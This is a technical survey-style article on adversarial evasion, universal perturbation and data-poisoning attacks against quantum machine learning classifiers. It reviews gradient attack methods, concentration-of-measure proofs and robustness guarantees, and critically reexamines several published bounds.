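# Universal, transferred and data-poisoning attacks on quantum machine learning models

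## Quantum classifiers and the attacks studied on them

Quantum machine learning uses quantum computers to learn patterns from data. Attack studies most often examine the quantum classifier, a quantum circuit with adjustable settings that assigns a class label to an input, such as the digit shown in a small image. Many papers call it a quantum neural network. As with ordinary neural networks, carefully chosen changes to the data can make quantum classifiers fail far more often than random errors of the same size would. An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, and a poisoning attack alters the data used to train it.

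*Hardening Quantum Machine Learning Against Adversaries* (2017) gives an early definition of quantum poisoning, in which the attacker replaces some fraction of the training vectors with vectors of their own choosing. In *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, Lu, Duan and Deng (2020) simulated evasion attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits and physical states. In *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, Gong and Deng (2021) asked whether one altered input can fool many classifiers and whether one alteration can make a classifier mislabel many inputs. Almost all experiments in the field have simulated small circuits on ordinary computers.

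### Qubits, gates and measurement

A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has a state that combines both:

|ψ⟩ = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1.

The symbols |0⟩ and |1⟩ stand for the two basic states, and the complex numbers α and β are the amplitudes. Measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it replaces the combination with the state it found. One run of a circuit therefore yields one string of bits. To estimate a probability, the experimenter must run and measure the same circuit many times.

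A state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every string of n bits, so two qubits have four (for 00, 01, 10 and 11). Each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so a few qubits can hold a long list of numbers, but simulating large circuits takes a great deal of computation.

A gate multiplies the state by a unitary matrix U, which means that U†U is the identity, where U† is the conjugate transpose of U. Unitary matrices are reversible and preserve the length of a state vector and the angle between any two, which matters for the universal attacks below. The rotation gate R_Y(θ), for example, turns |0⟩ into cos(θ/2)|0⟩ + sin(θ/2)|1⟩. Some gates act on two qubits, such as the controlled-NOT, which flips one qubit if the other is 1. These gates can entangle the qubits, so that the state of the pair can't be described by describing each qubit separately.

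A vector of amplitudes describes a qubit whose state is fully known. When noise makes the state uncertain, physicists use a density matrix, written ρ, whose diagonal entries are the probabilities of the measurement outcomes. For example, a qubit in an equal combination of |0⟩ and |1⟩ and a qubit set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss both give each outcome half the time when measured directly. But the density matrix of the first has ½ in all four entries, while that of the second has ½ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. A suitable rotation makes the first qubit always give 0 but leaves the second as random as before. Noise tends to shrink the off-diagonal entries, and much of what a quantum circuit can compute depends on them.

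### From an image to a label

A quantum circuit can process an image of four pixels with brightness 1, 2, 2 and 4 only after an encoding step writes these numbers into qubits. The attack studies mostly use one of two encoding schemes.

Amplitude encoding scales the list of numbers x to length 1 and uses the results as amplitudes:

|ψ_x⟩ = (1/‖x‖) Σ_k x_k |k⟩.

The length of the example is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5, so its state is 0.2|00⟩ + 0.4|01⟩ + 0.4|10⟩ + 0.8|11⟩. Four pixels fit into two qubits, and d features fit into log₂ d qubits, rounded up. The scaling discards overall brightness, so doubling every pixel gives the same state.

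Angle encoding gives each feature a qubit of its own and writes the feature as a rotation:

|ψ_x⟩ = R_Y(x₁)|0⟩ ⊗ R_Y(x₂)|0⟩ ⊗ … ⊗ R_Y(x_d)|0⟩,

where ⊗ joins separate qubits into one system. The four-pixel image now needs four qubits. Conventions vary here. Lu and colleagues describe a version that rescales each feature to lie between 0 and π/2 and prepares cos(x)|0⟩ + sin(x)|1⟩, which is R_Y(2x)|0⟩. The same change in a feature then turns the qubit twice as far as in the formula above, so perturbation sizes from two angle-encoded studies may not be comparable as printed.

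The difference in qubit count between amplitude and angle encoding grows quickly with the number of features. Lu and colleagues shrank the MNIST images of handwritten digits from 28×28 to 16×16 pixels, leaving 256 features. Amplitude encoding stores these in 8 qubits, since 2⁸ = 256. Angle encoding with one feature per qubit takes 256 qubits, and a full simulation would have to track 2²⁵⁶ amplitudes, a 78-digit number, so they used only amplitude encoding. On a physical device, angle encoding needs just one rotation per qubit, whereas preparing an arbitrary amplitude-encoded state takes a circuit whose depth grows with the number of features. Researchers who choose angle encoding tend to compress the data first. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for instance, the evasion attacks are applied after scaling and principal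 component analysis (a standard way of reducing many features to a few). They change the rotation angles, not the raw network records, and an attacker who controls only the raw traffic may be unable to produce the same change.

The encoded data then passes through the trained circuit. For two-class problems, the circuit used by Lu and colleagues adds one output qubit to the eight data qubits. Each layer rotates every qubit by three adjustable angles and then entangles the qubits with controlled-NOT gates. Measuring the output qubit at the end gives a probability for each class, and the larger one determines the label. These models are small by current standards. The eight classifiers that Gong and Deng trained have between 44 and 279 adjustable parameters. Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used a hybrid design in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that includes its own experiments. They measured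 all the qubits and passed the averages to an ordinary neural network layer, which chose the label.

Training sets the angles. A loss function compares the circuit's class probabilities g_k with the correct label, usually through the cross-entropy

L = −Σ_k a_k log g_k,

where a_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss is low when the circuit gives the correct class a high probability. An ordinary computer adjusts the angles step by step to reduce the average loss over the training set, and it needs the gradient for this, that is, the rate at which the loss changes with each angle. For many gates there is an exact way to obtain it from measurements, the parameter-shift rule: run the circuit with one angle increased by π/2 and again with it decreased by π/2, and take half the difference of the measured averages.

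### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Finding one reverses the logic of training. The attacker keeps the angles of the circuit fixed and looks for the small change δ to the input x that raises the loss most:

maximise L(h(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where h is the trained classifier, y the correct label and ε the largest change allowed. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead. With only two classes the distinction disappears.

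The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each feature, keeps only the sign, and moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Suppose the gradient signs for the four-pixel state (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8) are +, −, + and −, and ε is 0.1. Adding ε times each sign gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7), which must be rescaled to length 1 to be a valid quantum state.

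The basic iterative method repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and recomputes the gradient each time. In the quantum version, qBIM, Lu and colleagues restore the state to length 1 after every step. The closely related projected gradient descent (PGD) moves the input back to the nearest point within the allowed distance ε of the original after each step, and it usually starts from a random point in that region. Iterative attacks generally find stronger examples than FGSM at the same ε, but they require more gradient computations.

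How small is a small change? For encoded data many studies answer with fidelity, the closeness of two quantum states on a scale from 0 to 1:

F = |⟨ψ_adv|ψ_orig⟩|².

For the four-pixel example, F is about 0.96. Some authors, including Gong and Deng in one of their proofs, omit the square, which gives 0.98 for the same pair of states. Fidelity is only loosely related to what a person sees, so a high value does not guarantee that an altered image looks natural.

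### Universal and transferred attacks

An ordinary adversarial example is an input altered in a way tailored to that input and to one model. The literature uses "universal" for attacks that drop either restriction. A universal adversarial example is one altered input that fools several different models, while a universal perturbation is one fixed change that makes a single model misclassify many different inputs.

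The difference shows in what the attacker adds up. To make a universal adversarial example from the state |ψ_j⟩, Gong and Deng look for a change U_j that maximises the summed loss of all k classifiers on that one input:

Σᵢ L(hᵢ(U_j|ψ_j⟩), y_j), with i running over the classifiers.

For a universal perturbation they look for a single U that maximises the average loss of one classifier over M inputs:

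(1/M) Σ_j L(h(U|ψ_j⟩), y_j), with j running over the inputs.

They use qBIM for both. In practice, U is a layer of single-qubit gates, each close to the identity, added before the classifier.

Such a change to the encoded state is a unitary perturbation. An additive perturbation is a vector that the attacker adds to the classical data before encoding. Anil, Vinod and Narayan (2024), in *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, give a practical reason to study additive attacks: someone who supplies data may never touch the quantum state, because the encoded data goes directly into the classifier. (Lu and colleagues use "additive" for independent changes to the components of the state vector, and call attacks through single-qubit gates "functional".)

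For a single input, a unitary perturbation can reproduce any additive one, since some unitary matrix always maps one state to another. This does not hold for universal perturbations under amplitude encoding. Adding the same vector to many images and rescaling them pulls them towards that vector and therefore towards each other, which no unitary matrix can do because unitary matrices preserve the angles between states. Under angle encoding, universal additive and unitary perturbations can be equivalent. Rotations about the same axis add, so R_Y(x + δ) = R_Y(δ)R_Y(x), and a fixed addition to the features is equivalent to a fixed layer of rotation gates, provided that the circuit encodes the data only once. Some circuits, including that of Nowmi and colleagues, can encode the same features again in later layers.

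In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the change on one model, the surrogate, and uses it on another, the target. The surrogate may be a quantum classifier or an ordinary neural network. A universal adversarial example need not involve transfer, since the attacker may have computed it with full knowledge of every model it fools. If it also fools a model that was not used to compute it, that is evidence of transfer.

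### Tampering with training data

Poisoning takes place before or during training. In its simplest form, label flipping, the attacker gives some inputs wrong labels without changing the inputs themselves. In the 2026 intrusion-detection study, some of the network attacks are labeled "benign" during training. The labels are flipped before the data is split into training and validation sets, so the defender also selects the model using corrupted labels.

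Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct and changes the inputs slightly. A human reviewer who compares inputs with labels may then find nothing wrong.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. *Q-Detection* (2025) describes BadNets, in which the attacker adds training samples that carry a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, and labels them with the class the trigger should later produce. The Narcissus attack builds its trigger from features already salient in the samples and leaves the labels unchanged, which makes it a clean-label backdoor. A backdoored model should perform normally on ordinary inputs, so a study has to report accuracy on clean data as well as the trigger's success. The QTrojan attack puts the backdoor in the circuit itself and uses no poisoned data.

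The poison ratio is the share of all training samples that the attacker alters, but some papers calculate the rate from a different total. The intrusion-detection study uses rates of 5%, 10% and 15% of the samples labelled as attacks. If half the training samples were labelled as attacks, a 10% rate would be a poison ratio of 5%.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole model. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) includes the architecture, parameters, loss function, gradients and training data in this knowledge. FGSM, PGD and qBIM need gradients, so they assume white-box access, at least to a surrogate model. A grey-box attacker knows part of the model, for example the encoding circuit or the encoded states, but not the trained angles. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. Cloud providers and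 suppliers of training data are the usual examples of such attackers.

"Black-box" covers a wide range of assumptions about the attacker. Gong and Deng distinguish an attacker who has the training data but cannot see the model, one who can send the model chosen queries, and one who can only collect input-output pairs. Their own black-box test gives the attacker full knowledge of one classifier and the same training and test data that all the other classifiers use, which is much more than an attacker who can only send queries would have. Nowmi and colleagues count label flipping as black-box because the attacker does not need to see the model, but the attacker must be able to write to the training set. Results depend separately on what the attacker is assumed to know and what the attacker is assumed to be able to change.

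### Noise

Present quantum devices make frequent errors. Razavi-Far and colleagues put typical error rates for qubits between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, against less than one in a trillion for classical hardware. The most common model of such errors in attack studies is depolarising noise, which randomises a qubit with a given probability, usually after each gate:

ρ → (1 − p)ρ + (p/3)(XρX + YρY + ZρZ).

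X, Y and Z are the Pauli matrices, which flip the qubit, its phase or both. In this formula, p is the probability that one of these three errors occurs. Nowmi and colleagues give the same formula but describe p as the probability of replacing the qubit with a completely random one. That probability is 4p/3, because a random replacement is equivalent to no error a quarter of the time. The qubit is therefore completely randomised at p = 0.75. If two studies report the same noise level but use these different definitions, the actual noise in one is a third higher than in the other.

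Unlike depolarising noise, an adversarial perturbation is chosen to raise the loss. Lu and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly in line with fidelity under random noise and much more steeply under attack.

### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly, and clean accuracy is its accuracy without an attack. Anil and colleagues use "misclassification rate" to mean the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack. For universal adversarial examples, Gong and Deng report the share of test inputs that fool every classifier in a set, which is a stricter measure than the classifiers' average error.

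Attack success rate is the least settled of the terms. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* defines it in two ways. For evasion, the rate covers only network attacks that the model detected before the perturbation. For poisoning, it covers all network attacks in the test set, including those that an unpoisoned model would have missed. Under the second definition, an unpoisoned model that misses 20% of network attacks already has a 20% attack success rate, so the figure is hard to interpret without that baseline.

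A hypothetical example shows how far the measures can diverge. A model classifies 700 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. After an evasion attack, it still classifies 420 of those correctly, and it still misclassifies the 300 it got wrong before.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the attack | 420 of 1,000 | 42% |
| Fall in accuracy | 70% − 42% | 28 percentage points |
| Misclassification rate | 280 of 700 | 40% |
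| Attack success rate over all inputs | 580 of 1,000 | 58% |
| Relative accuracy | 42% ÷ 70% | 60% |

Relative accuracy, the last row, divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. It allows a quick comparison of models with different clean accuracies, but it is misleading when one of those accuracies is low. Suppose that poisoning reduces two models to guessing between two classes, which gives both an accuracy of 50%. A model that began at 98% then has a relative accuracy of 51%. One that began at 55% has a relative accuracy of 91% and looks almost immune, though it had learned very little that the attack could destroy. Relative accuracy can also exaggerate the damage. A ten-class model that falls from 20% to 10% has lost half its accuracy, but that is a loss of ten points from a model that was already wrong four times out of five. Relative accuracy can be interpreted only alongside the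 clean accuracy and the number of classes.

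## What proofs show about universal attacks

A proof can cover circuits far too large to simulate, whatever their design and training, but it relies on set assumptions about which inputs occur and how to measure the size of a change. The best-known proofs about universal attacks assume that inputs are drawn at random from all possible quantum states, and most disputes over what these proofs mean concern that assumption.

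### Concentration of measure

For any two-class circuit that reads the label from one qubit, the gap between the two class probabilities averages zero over n-qubit states drawn uniformly at random (from the Haar measure). The gap's standard deviation is 1/√(d + 1), where d = 2ⁿ is the number of amplitudes, which gives about 0.06 for 8 qubits and 0.001 for 20. Almost every random state of many qubits is therefore close to the decision boundary, and a small change in the right direction moves it across.

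This is a case of concentration of measure, a geometric property of many high-dimensional spaces: any region that fills at least half of the space comes very close to nearly every point in it. Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, applied it to quantum classifiers. They work with unitary matrices in place of states, because every state is the result of applying some unitary U to a fixed starting state. The distance between two unitaries is the Hilbert–Schmidt distance,

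D(U, V)² = Tr[(U − V)†(U − V)],

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. If a set contains at least half of all unitaries, the share lying farther than ε from it is at most

√2 · exp(−ε²d/4).

For 8 qubits and ε = 0.3, that share is below half a percent. The typical distance between two random unitaries of this size is √(2d), or about 23, so 0.3 is short by comparison.

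A trained classifier should misclassify far less than half of its inputs, so the argument needs a second step. Let μ be the share of unitaries that the classifier gets wrong. Expanding this error set by a distance ε₁, chosen so that √2 · exp(−ε₁²d/4) equals μ, makes it fill at least half of the space. Otherwise, the region outside the expanded set would fill more than half, and by concentration some point in that region would lie within ε₁ of an error. This is a contradiction, because every point within ε₁ of an error is already in the expanded set. Since the expanded set fills at least half of the space, expanding it again by ε₂ leaves out only a small share of the space. Most random inputs therefore lie within ε₁ + ε₂ of an error.

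μ must be above zero, but its size matters little because it enters through a logarithm. The argument proves that an error lies nearby but gives no method for finding it. Liu and Wittek note that the nearest errors may be so rare that random noise would never hit them.

### Several classifiers and one input

Gong and Deng extended this to k classifiers. Their Theorem 1 covers inputs drawn at random from all unitaries. Let μ now be the smallest error rate among the classifiers. The "universal adversarial risk" is then at least R₀ if

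ε² ≥ (4/d) · ln[2k / (μ(1 − R₀))].

For eight classifiers that each err on 5% of inputs and a target risk of one half, the logarithm is ln 640, or about 6.5. This gives ε ≈ 0.32 for 8 qubits (d = 256) and ε ≈ 0.005 for 20 qubits. The number of classifiers has little effect on ε. For 8 qubits, ε is 0.26 with one classifier and 0.42 with a thousand.

The result for one classifier extends to k classifiers if each leaves at most a share (1 − R₀)/k of inputs uncovered, because the total uncovered share is then at most 1 − R₀. In the example, 93.75% of all inputs must lie within ε of each error set. This stricter requirement produces the factor k inside the logarithm. Gong and Deng say the perturbation strength increases by order ln k/2ⁿ, which is correct for ε² but not for ε.

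How to read these numbers depends on the scale of the distance in the theorem, how the two expansions combine, and what "universal" means.

The theorem concerns the unnormalised Hilbert–Schmidt distance, although the paper's supplement calls the metric "normalized". The proof uses the curvature value for the unnormalised distance, d/2, and Liu and Wittek write the distance out in that form. On this scale, 0.32 is about 1.4% of the typical distance between two random unitaries of 8 qubits. Normalising usually means dividing D² by d, which would put two random unitaries about 1.4 apart at any size and make 0.32 a large change.

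The proof also sets ε = ε₁ + ε₂ but then computes ε² as ε₁² + ε₂², which is too small. *Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2020) adds the two distances directly in its single-classifier bound. Doing the same for eight classifiers raises the 8-qubit figure from 0.32 to 0.45. A sharper argument might still justify 0.32, but the published proof supports only 0.45. The exponential decline with the number of qubits is the same either way.

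The theorem concerns the universal adversarial risk, which Gong and Deng define as the share of inputs that lie within ε of an error of every classifier. The errors can differ, so an input counts even if it needs one change to fool the first classifier and another to fool the second. A true universal adversarial example has to fool them all with the same change, which requires the classifiers to have errors in common. If no state is misclassified by all eight, no such example exists at any ε, because an error in the paper is a mismatch with the true label of the altered state.

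The supplement also treats the case of shared errors, where the single-classifier argument applies directly to the set of inputs that all the classifiers misclassify. The required distance then depends on the size of that set. If eight classifiers each misclassify 5% of inputs, independently of one another, all eight misclassify about 4 in 100 billion. For 8 qubits this gives ε ≈ 0.74, and ε² grows roughly in proportion to k rather than to log k. Real classifiers trained on the same data probably share far more errors. Gong and Deng found that all eight of their classifiers misclassified five of 100 test states before any attack.

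| Distance ε for eight classifiers, μ = 0.05, R₀ = 0.5 | 8 qubits | 20 qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Near some error of each classifier, formula as published | 0.32 | 0.005 |
| The same, with ε₁ and ε₂ added directly | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| One altered state that fools all eight, independent errors | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| For comparison: typical distance between two random unitaries | 23 | 1,448 |

Attack studies usually report fidelity between states, so these distances need converting. If two unitaries are ε apart, the states they prepare from the same starting state have an overlap of at least 1 − ε²/2, and fidelity is the square of the overlap. At 8 qubits (ε = 0.45), the fidelity is at least 0.81, so the theorem allows a noticeable change to the state. At 20 qubits (ε = 0.007), it is at least 0.99995, so the change is almost undetectable.

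Liu and Wittek use a stronger conversion, in which the loss of overlap shrinks as 1/d² rather than 1/d as above. Their derivation replaces an average over all basis states with the value for the particular starting state, and this can fail. For example, a unitary that rotates only two basis states into each other can change those two considerably while adding little to the Hilbert–Schmidt distance. This affects one of their main conclusions, that a user who receives states from an untrusted supplier would need a number of copies growing as d⁴ to check that nobody has perturbed them. The weaker conversion reduces this to d². For 20 qubits, the number of copies falls from about 10²⁴ to about 10¹², which is still far too many to be practical.

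### One perturbation and many inputs

In Theorem 1, the attacker can tailor the perturbation to each input. A universal perturbation must be the same for every input, which severely restricts unitary attacks. Applying a fixed unitary to a uniformly random state gives another uniformly random state, so the classifier receives the same distribution of inputs as before and makes errors at the same rate.

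The first half of Gong and Deng's Theorem 2 puts this in statistical form. Apply a fixed unitary to m random inputs, and let R_E be the share that the classifier then gets wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R_E − μ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

For 100 inputs and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.14. With 95% probability, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 5% would therefore misclassify at most 19 of the 100 inputs after the perturbation. Gong and Deng also conclude that adding one unitary perturbation to all possible inputs does not raise the average risk, but they note that it may raise the error on a particular finite set, which is what their simulations try to do. The inequality does not cover those simulations because it applies only to a perturbation chosen independently of the inputs, and the attack optimises the perturbation on those inputs.

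The theorem's definition of error may also differ from a user's, because it compares the classifier's answer with the true label of the perturbed state. Suppose the true class depends on whether the first qubit is 0 or 1, and the attacker flips that qubit in every input. A perfect classifier then reverses all its answers. By the theorem's definition it makes no errors, since the true labels have changed as well, but a user who expects the original labels would find every answer wrong. The two definitions nearly always agree for small changes to photographs, but they can disagree for random quantum states, because the true boundary between the classes, like the classifier's, lies close to almost every state.

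The second half of Theorem 2 is a lower bound on the risk. Averaged over all possible true labellings and training sets,

average risk ≥ 1 − d′(N² + d + 1) / (d(d + 1)),

where N is the number of training samples and d′ the number of labels. As d grows the right-hand side approaches 1, and Gong and Deng conclude in the journal version, as in the preprint, that the expected risk of a general quantum classifier "goes to unity".

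For 8 qubits, two labels and ten training samples, the formula puts the average risk at 98.9% or more. This cannot be right for label errors. With two labels, a classifier that guesses is wrong half the time, and if a classifier were almost always wrong, swapping its two answers would make it almost perfect.

The number comes from a proof in the supplement, which starts from a "no free lunch" theorem, a result about how badly any learner does when every possible truth is equally likely. The risk in that theorem is a distance between the output state of the true process and that of the learned circuit. In a high-dimensional space two unrelated states are almost orthogonal, so this risk approaches 1. To turn it into a rate of label errors, Gong and Deng assume that a correct label forces the two output states to overlap by at least 1/d′. That holds if the output is a single small system with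 d′ dimensions, but not for the full n-qubit state, where two outputs can agree on the qubit that carries the label and still be orthogonal because of the other qubits. A learner that knows nothing about the true process gets labels wrong at a rate of (d′ − 1)/d′, which is one half for two classes.

The bound also stops being useful once there is a reasonable amount of data. At 8 qubits with two labels, it is negative from 181 training samples onwards. It also averages over labellings with no pattern, whereas real tasks have patterns that a model can learn. The eight classifiers in the paper, for example, reached accuracies of 92% to 96% on the quantum states they were trained to sort.

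This second inequality concerns the difficulty of learning and contains no perturbation. Neither half of Theorem 2 proves that a small fixed unitary can do harm, although Anil and colleagues cite the paper as a theoretical demonstration that universal unitary perturbations exist. The evidence for such perturbations comes from the paper's simulations.

### Additive perturbations large enough to override the input

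The limit on unitary perturbations does not apply to additive ones, which add the same vector p to every input before amplitude encoding. If p is long enough, every encoded state is close to the encoding of p, and the classifier assigns them all to the class it gives p. Anil and colleagues used this to prove that universal additive perturbations exist for noiseless classifiers.

Their proof has two parts. One bounds how far the rescaled sum can remain from the direction of p, given the length of p and inputs of length 1. The other bounds how much the class probabilities can differ between two nearby inputs. The probability of class c for an input x has the form

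P(c) = x†Mx,

where the matrix M describes the circuit and the final measurement together. Anil and colleagues show that if two inputs are a distance ε apart, their probabilities for a class differ by at most d(ε² + 2ε). Combining the parts, every input receives the label of p if

‖p‖ ≥ 2 / (ε_c√(4 − ε_c²)), with ε_c = √(1 + g/(2d)) − 1.

Here g is the gap between the two highest class probabilities when the classifier receives p alone.

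For a 16×16 image, d is 256. With a gap of 0.5, the formula requires a perturbation about 2,000 times as long as the input, which would effectively replace the image with another one.

Most of this number is an artefact of the proof. The factor d comes from bounding M by its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, which can be as large as d. But x†Mx is a probability for every x of length 1, so no eigenvalue can exceed 1. Using the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace removes the factor d and reduces the required length to about 8.5 times that of the input. Liao and colleagues also first derived a bound containing a trace, but replaced it with one based on the distance between the quantum states because the first becomes very weak in high dimensions. Applied here, this second bound gives a simpler condition, that p must be longer than 2/g, which is 4 times the length of the input in this example.

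Even a factor of 4 replaces the input more than it perturbs it. If the input is orthogonal to p, the altered state has a fidelity of only 1/17, or about 6%, with the original. Images overlap more than that because their pixels are never negative, but the altered image would still consist mainly of p. The guaranteed damage is also limited, because the classifier gives every altered input the same answer, which is correct for half of the inputs if there are two equally common classes.

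A second theorem covers shorter perturbations but guarantees the result only for some inputs. If p is half as long as the input and the gap is again 0.5, the published formula covers only inputs whose cosine similarity with p is at least 0.9999997, which are near copies of p. Without the factor d, the threshold is 0.984. Most inputs that similar to p would have received its label anyway, because the same argument covers those above 0.993 with no perturbation at all.

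Anil and colleagues state that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they do not claim that these perturbations are the best available. They prove that a universal additive attack of some size is possible in principle. Whether an attack small enough for a person to overlook would work depends on the data and the classifier, so they test this in simulation.

### Real data are not random states

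The main objection to the concentration results is that nobody classifies random quantum states. Liao and colleagues develop this objection for angle-encoded images, where each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, is rescaled to an angle between 0 and π/2. For a single pixel, the encoded states form an arc of one circle on the sphere that represents all the states of a qubit. For many pixels, a random draw from all states has probability zero of producing one of the encoded states.

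Whether the theorem gives a bound for a classifier that separates images of 0 from images of 1 depends on how the classifier treats states that represent neither. If those states form a third class, that class has essentially all of the Haar measure. Nearly every random state is then deep inside the third class, and the theorem gives no bound because it requires a second region. If the classifier instead divides all states equally between "0" and "1", the theorem applies, and almost every random state is close to the boundary. The images could still all be far from the boundary, because this result is only about random states.

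The same holds for the data in the simulations. Amplitude encoding of a 256-pixel image produces only real, non-negative amplitudes. The probability that a random vector of 256 real numbers has no negative entry is 2⁻²⁵⁶, and a random quantum state has complex amplitudes as well. Gong and Deng's physical dataset is narrower still. It contains the lowest-energy states of a chain of magnetic spins, and each state is determined by the strength of an applied field, so the whole dataset lies on one curve.

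Theorem 1 provides no bound for a given dataset, so Gong and Deng are inaccurate when they describe the vulnerability as independent of the classifiers' structures "and the input datasets". Their conclusion correctly acknowledges that legitimate samples may occupy only a tiny part of the space, which might make defence possible.

Liao and colleagues also studied what concentration implies for more realistic data. They assumed that the images come from a generator, a smooth function that turns a list of Gaussian random numbers into an image, as many image-generation systems do. Gaussian distributions also concentrate, so if no class has more than half of the probability, at least 95% of the random lists lie within about 2.5 standard deviations of a list belonging to another class, however long the lists are. A smooth generator turns nearby lists into nearby images, so most images are within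 a limited distance of an image with a different label.

This distance shrinks much more slowly as the system grows. For generators that limit the total change in pixel brightness, the upper bound on the perturbation falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of qubits, which equals the number of pixels. Going from 8 to 20 qubits reduces the bound by a factor of 1.6. For random states, Liao and colleagues give a decline that scales as 1/2ⁿ, which is a factor of about 4,000 over the same range. Their scaling includes the same extra 1/√d as Liu and Wittek's conversion, and without it the decline is a factor of 64.

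Liao and colleagues' 1/√n result removes a proof that quantum classifiers are extremely vulnerable on real images, but it doesn't prove that they are robust. It is only an upper limit on robustness, and the true value can be far below it. They note that on some datasets, advanced classical networks are ten to a hundred times less robust than a similar limit would allow. The 1/√n rate also depends on the encoding, and they leave amplitude encoding aside.

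An attacker also does not have to stay within the set of realistic images. Training constrains a classifier's answers on data like its training data, but its answers on other inputs may be arbitrary. Liao and colleagues distinguish attacks that move from one realistic image to another from attacks that may use any quantum state. Attacks that may use any state never need a larger change than those restricted to realistic images, and may need a much smaller one.

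Distance between quantum states is also a poor guide to what a change looks like. Under their encoding, changing every pixel by 0.1 leaves a fidelity of 0.82 for 8 pixels but only 0.002 for 256, although the visible change per pixel is the same. A theorem that limits the distance between states may therefore exclude a change that a person would barely notice in a large image.

### Guarantees of robustness

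Some proofs run in the opposite direction and establish that an attack below a certain size must fail. The simplest follows from the bound by Liao and colleagues already used for additive perturbations. The class probabilities of two states, summed over all classes, cannot differ by more than the trace norm of the difference between their density matrices. For two pure states with fidelity F, this equals 2√(1 − F). If the gap between the two most likely classes is g, no change can alter the label as long as

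F > 1 − g²/4.

An input with a gap of 0.5 is safe from every perturbation that keeps the fidelity above about 0.94, whether the attacker computed the perturbation for this input, for a thousand others or on another model. In the earlier four-pixel FGSM example, the fidelity was 0.96, so that step could not have changed the label assigned by any classifier with a gap above 0.4 on that input.

This fits with the concentration results, because the gap for a typical random state is tiny. With a gap of 0.06, the guarantee covers only perturbations that keep the fidelity above 0.999. A classifier's safety on real data thus depends on its gaps on that data, which researchers can measure by running the circuit repeatedly on each input. Most attack studies could report these gaps without extra experiments. The 2021 review *Recent advances for quantum classifiers* describes a more refined guarantee,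 in which a link to quantum hypothesis testing (the problem of telling two states apart by measurement) yields a tight condition on how much noise or tampering a classifier can tolerate.

Liao and colleagues also propose a way to protect a classifier from states outside the realistic set. The defender measures many copies of the incoming state one qubit at a time, finds the closest state that encodes an image, and classifies that state instead. They prove a minimum size for any successful attack on the modified classifier, but it is small. If an attacker restricted to realistic images needs a change of 0.5 in trace norm, the proven minimum for an unrestricted attack on 8 qubits is about 0.004, and it shrinks as qubits are added.

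Other guarantees assume a limited attacker. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe a scheme in which the defender scrambles the encoded data with a secret random unitary and undoes the scrambling inside the classifier. For an attacker who does not know the unitary, the gradients of the loss become exponentially small as qubits are added, so finding a harmful direction takes exponentially precise measurements. Adversarial examples still exist, because scrambling preserves all distances between states and leaves each input as close to an error as before. An attacker who computes a perturbation on a different model and applies it to the image before encoding needs no gradient from the protected classifier.

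The survey by Razavi-Far and colleagues also covers proofs based on quantum error correction, which spreads each qubit of information over several physical qubits so that the system can detect and repair local damage. These proofs apply to attackers who disturb the physical qubits slightly and locally. Gong and Deng's universal perturbation, a layer of single-qubit gates close to the identity, is such an attack if the attacker applies it to the protected qubits. The proofs do not cover an additive perturbation, because the encoder receives the altered image as ordinary input and the code then protects the altered data.

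## Simulations that construct universal perturbations

The existence proofs give no method for finding a universal perturbation, and their bounds are of little use for real images. Between 2021 and 2024, several researchers searched for such perturbations with gradient methods on simulated, noiseless circuits. Their results are early, and later attacks may succeed with smaller perturbations.

### One altered input for several classifiers

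Gong and Deng trained eight classifiers on the same two-class tasks. Two were quantum convolutional neural networks, in which gates act on neighbouring qubits and pooling layers then reduce the number of qubits in use. The other six were plain circuits with five to ten layers. The attacker had full knowledge of all eight. For each input, the attacker used qBIM with a step size of 0.02 to search for one layer of single-qubit gates that raised the classifiers' summed loss.

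Gong and Deng show two altered 16×16 images of handwritten digits, a 1 and a 9, that all eight classifiers misclassify with high confidence. Their fidelity with the originals is about 96%, and a person can still read both digits easily. The two images show that such examples exist, but not how often an attacker could make one.

The second dataset contains the lowest-energy states of the Ising model, the chain of magnetic spins described earlier, for field strengths between 0 and 2. The classifiers have to identify each state's phase, which is ferromagnetic below a strength of 1 (the spins tend to align with each other) and paramagnetic above it (they align with the field). Gong and Deng attacked three subsets of three classifiers each. The share of test states that fooled all three classifiers in a subset grew roughly linearly with the perturbation strength ε and reached 37% for each subset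 at ε = 0.18.

All eight classifiers misclassified five of the 100 test states before any perturbation, so any three of them jointly misclassified at least 5% of the states without an attack. The attack therefore added at most 32 percentage points.

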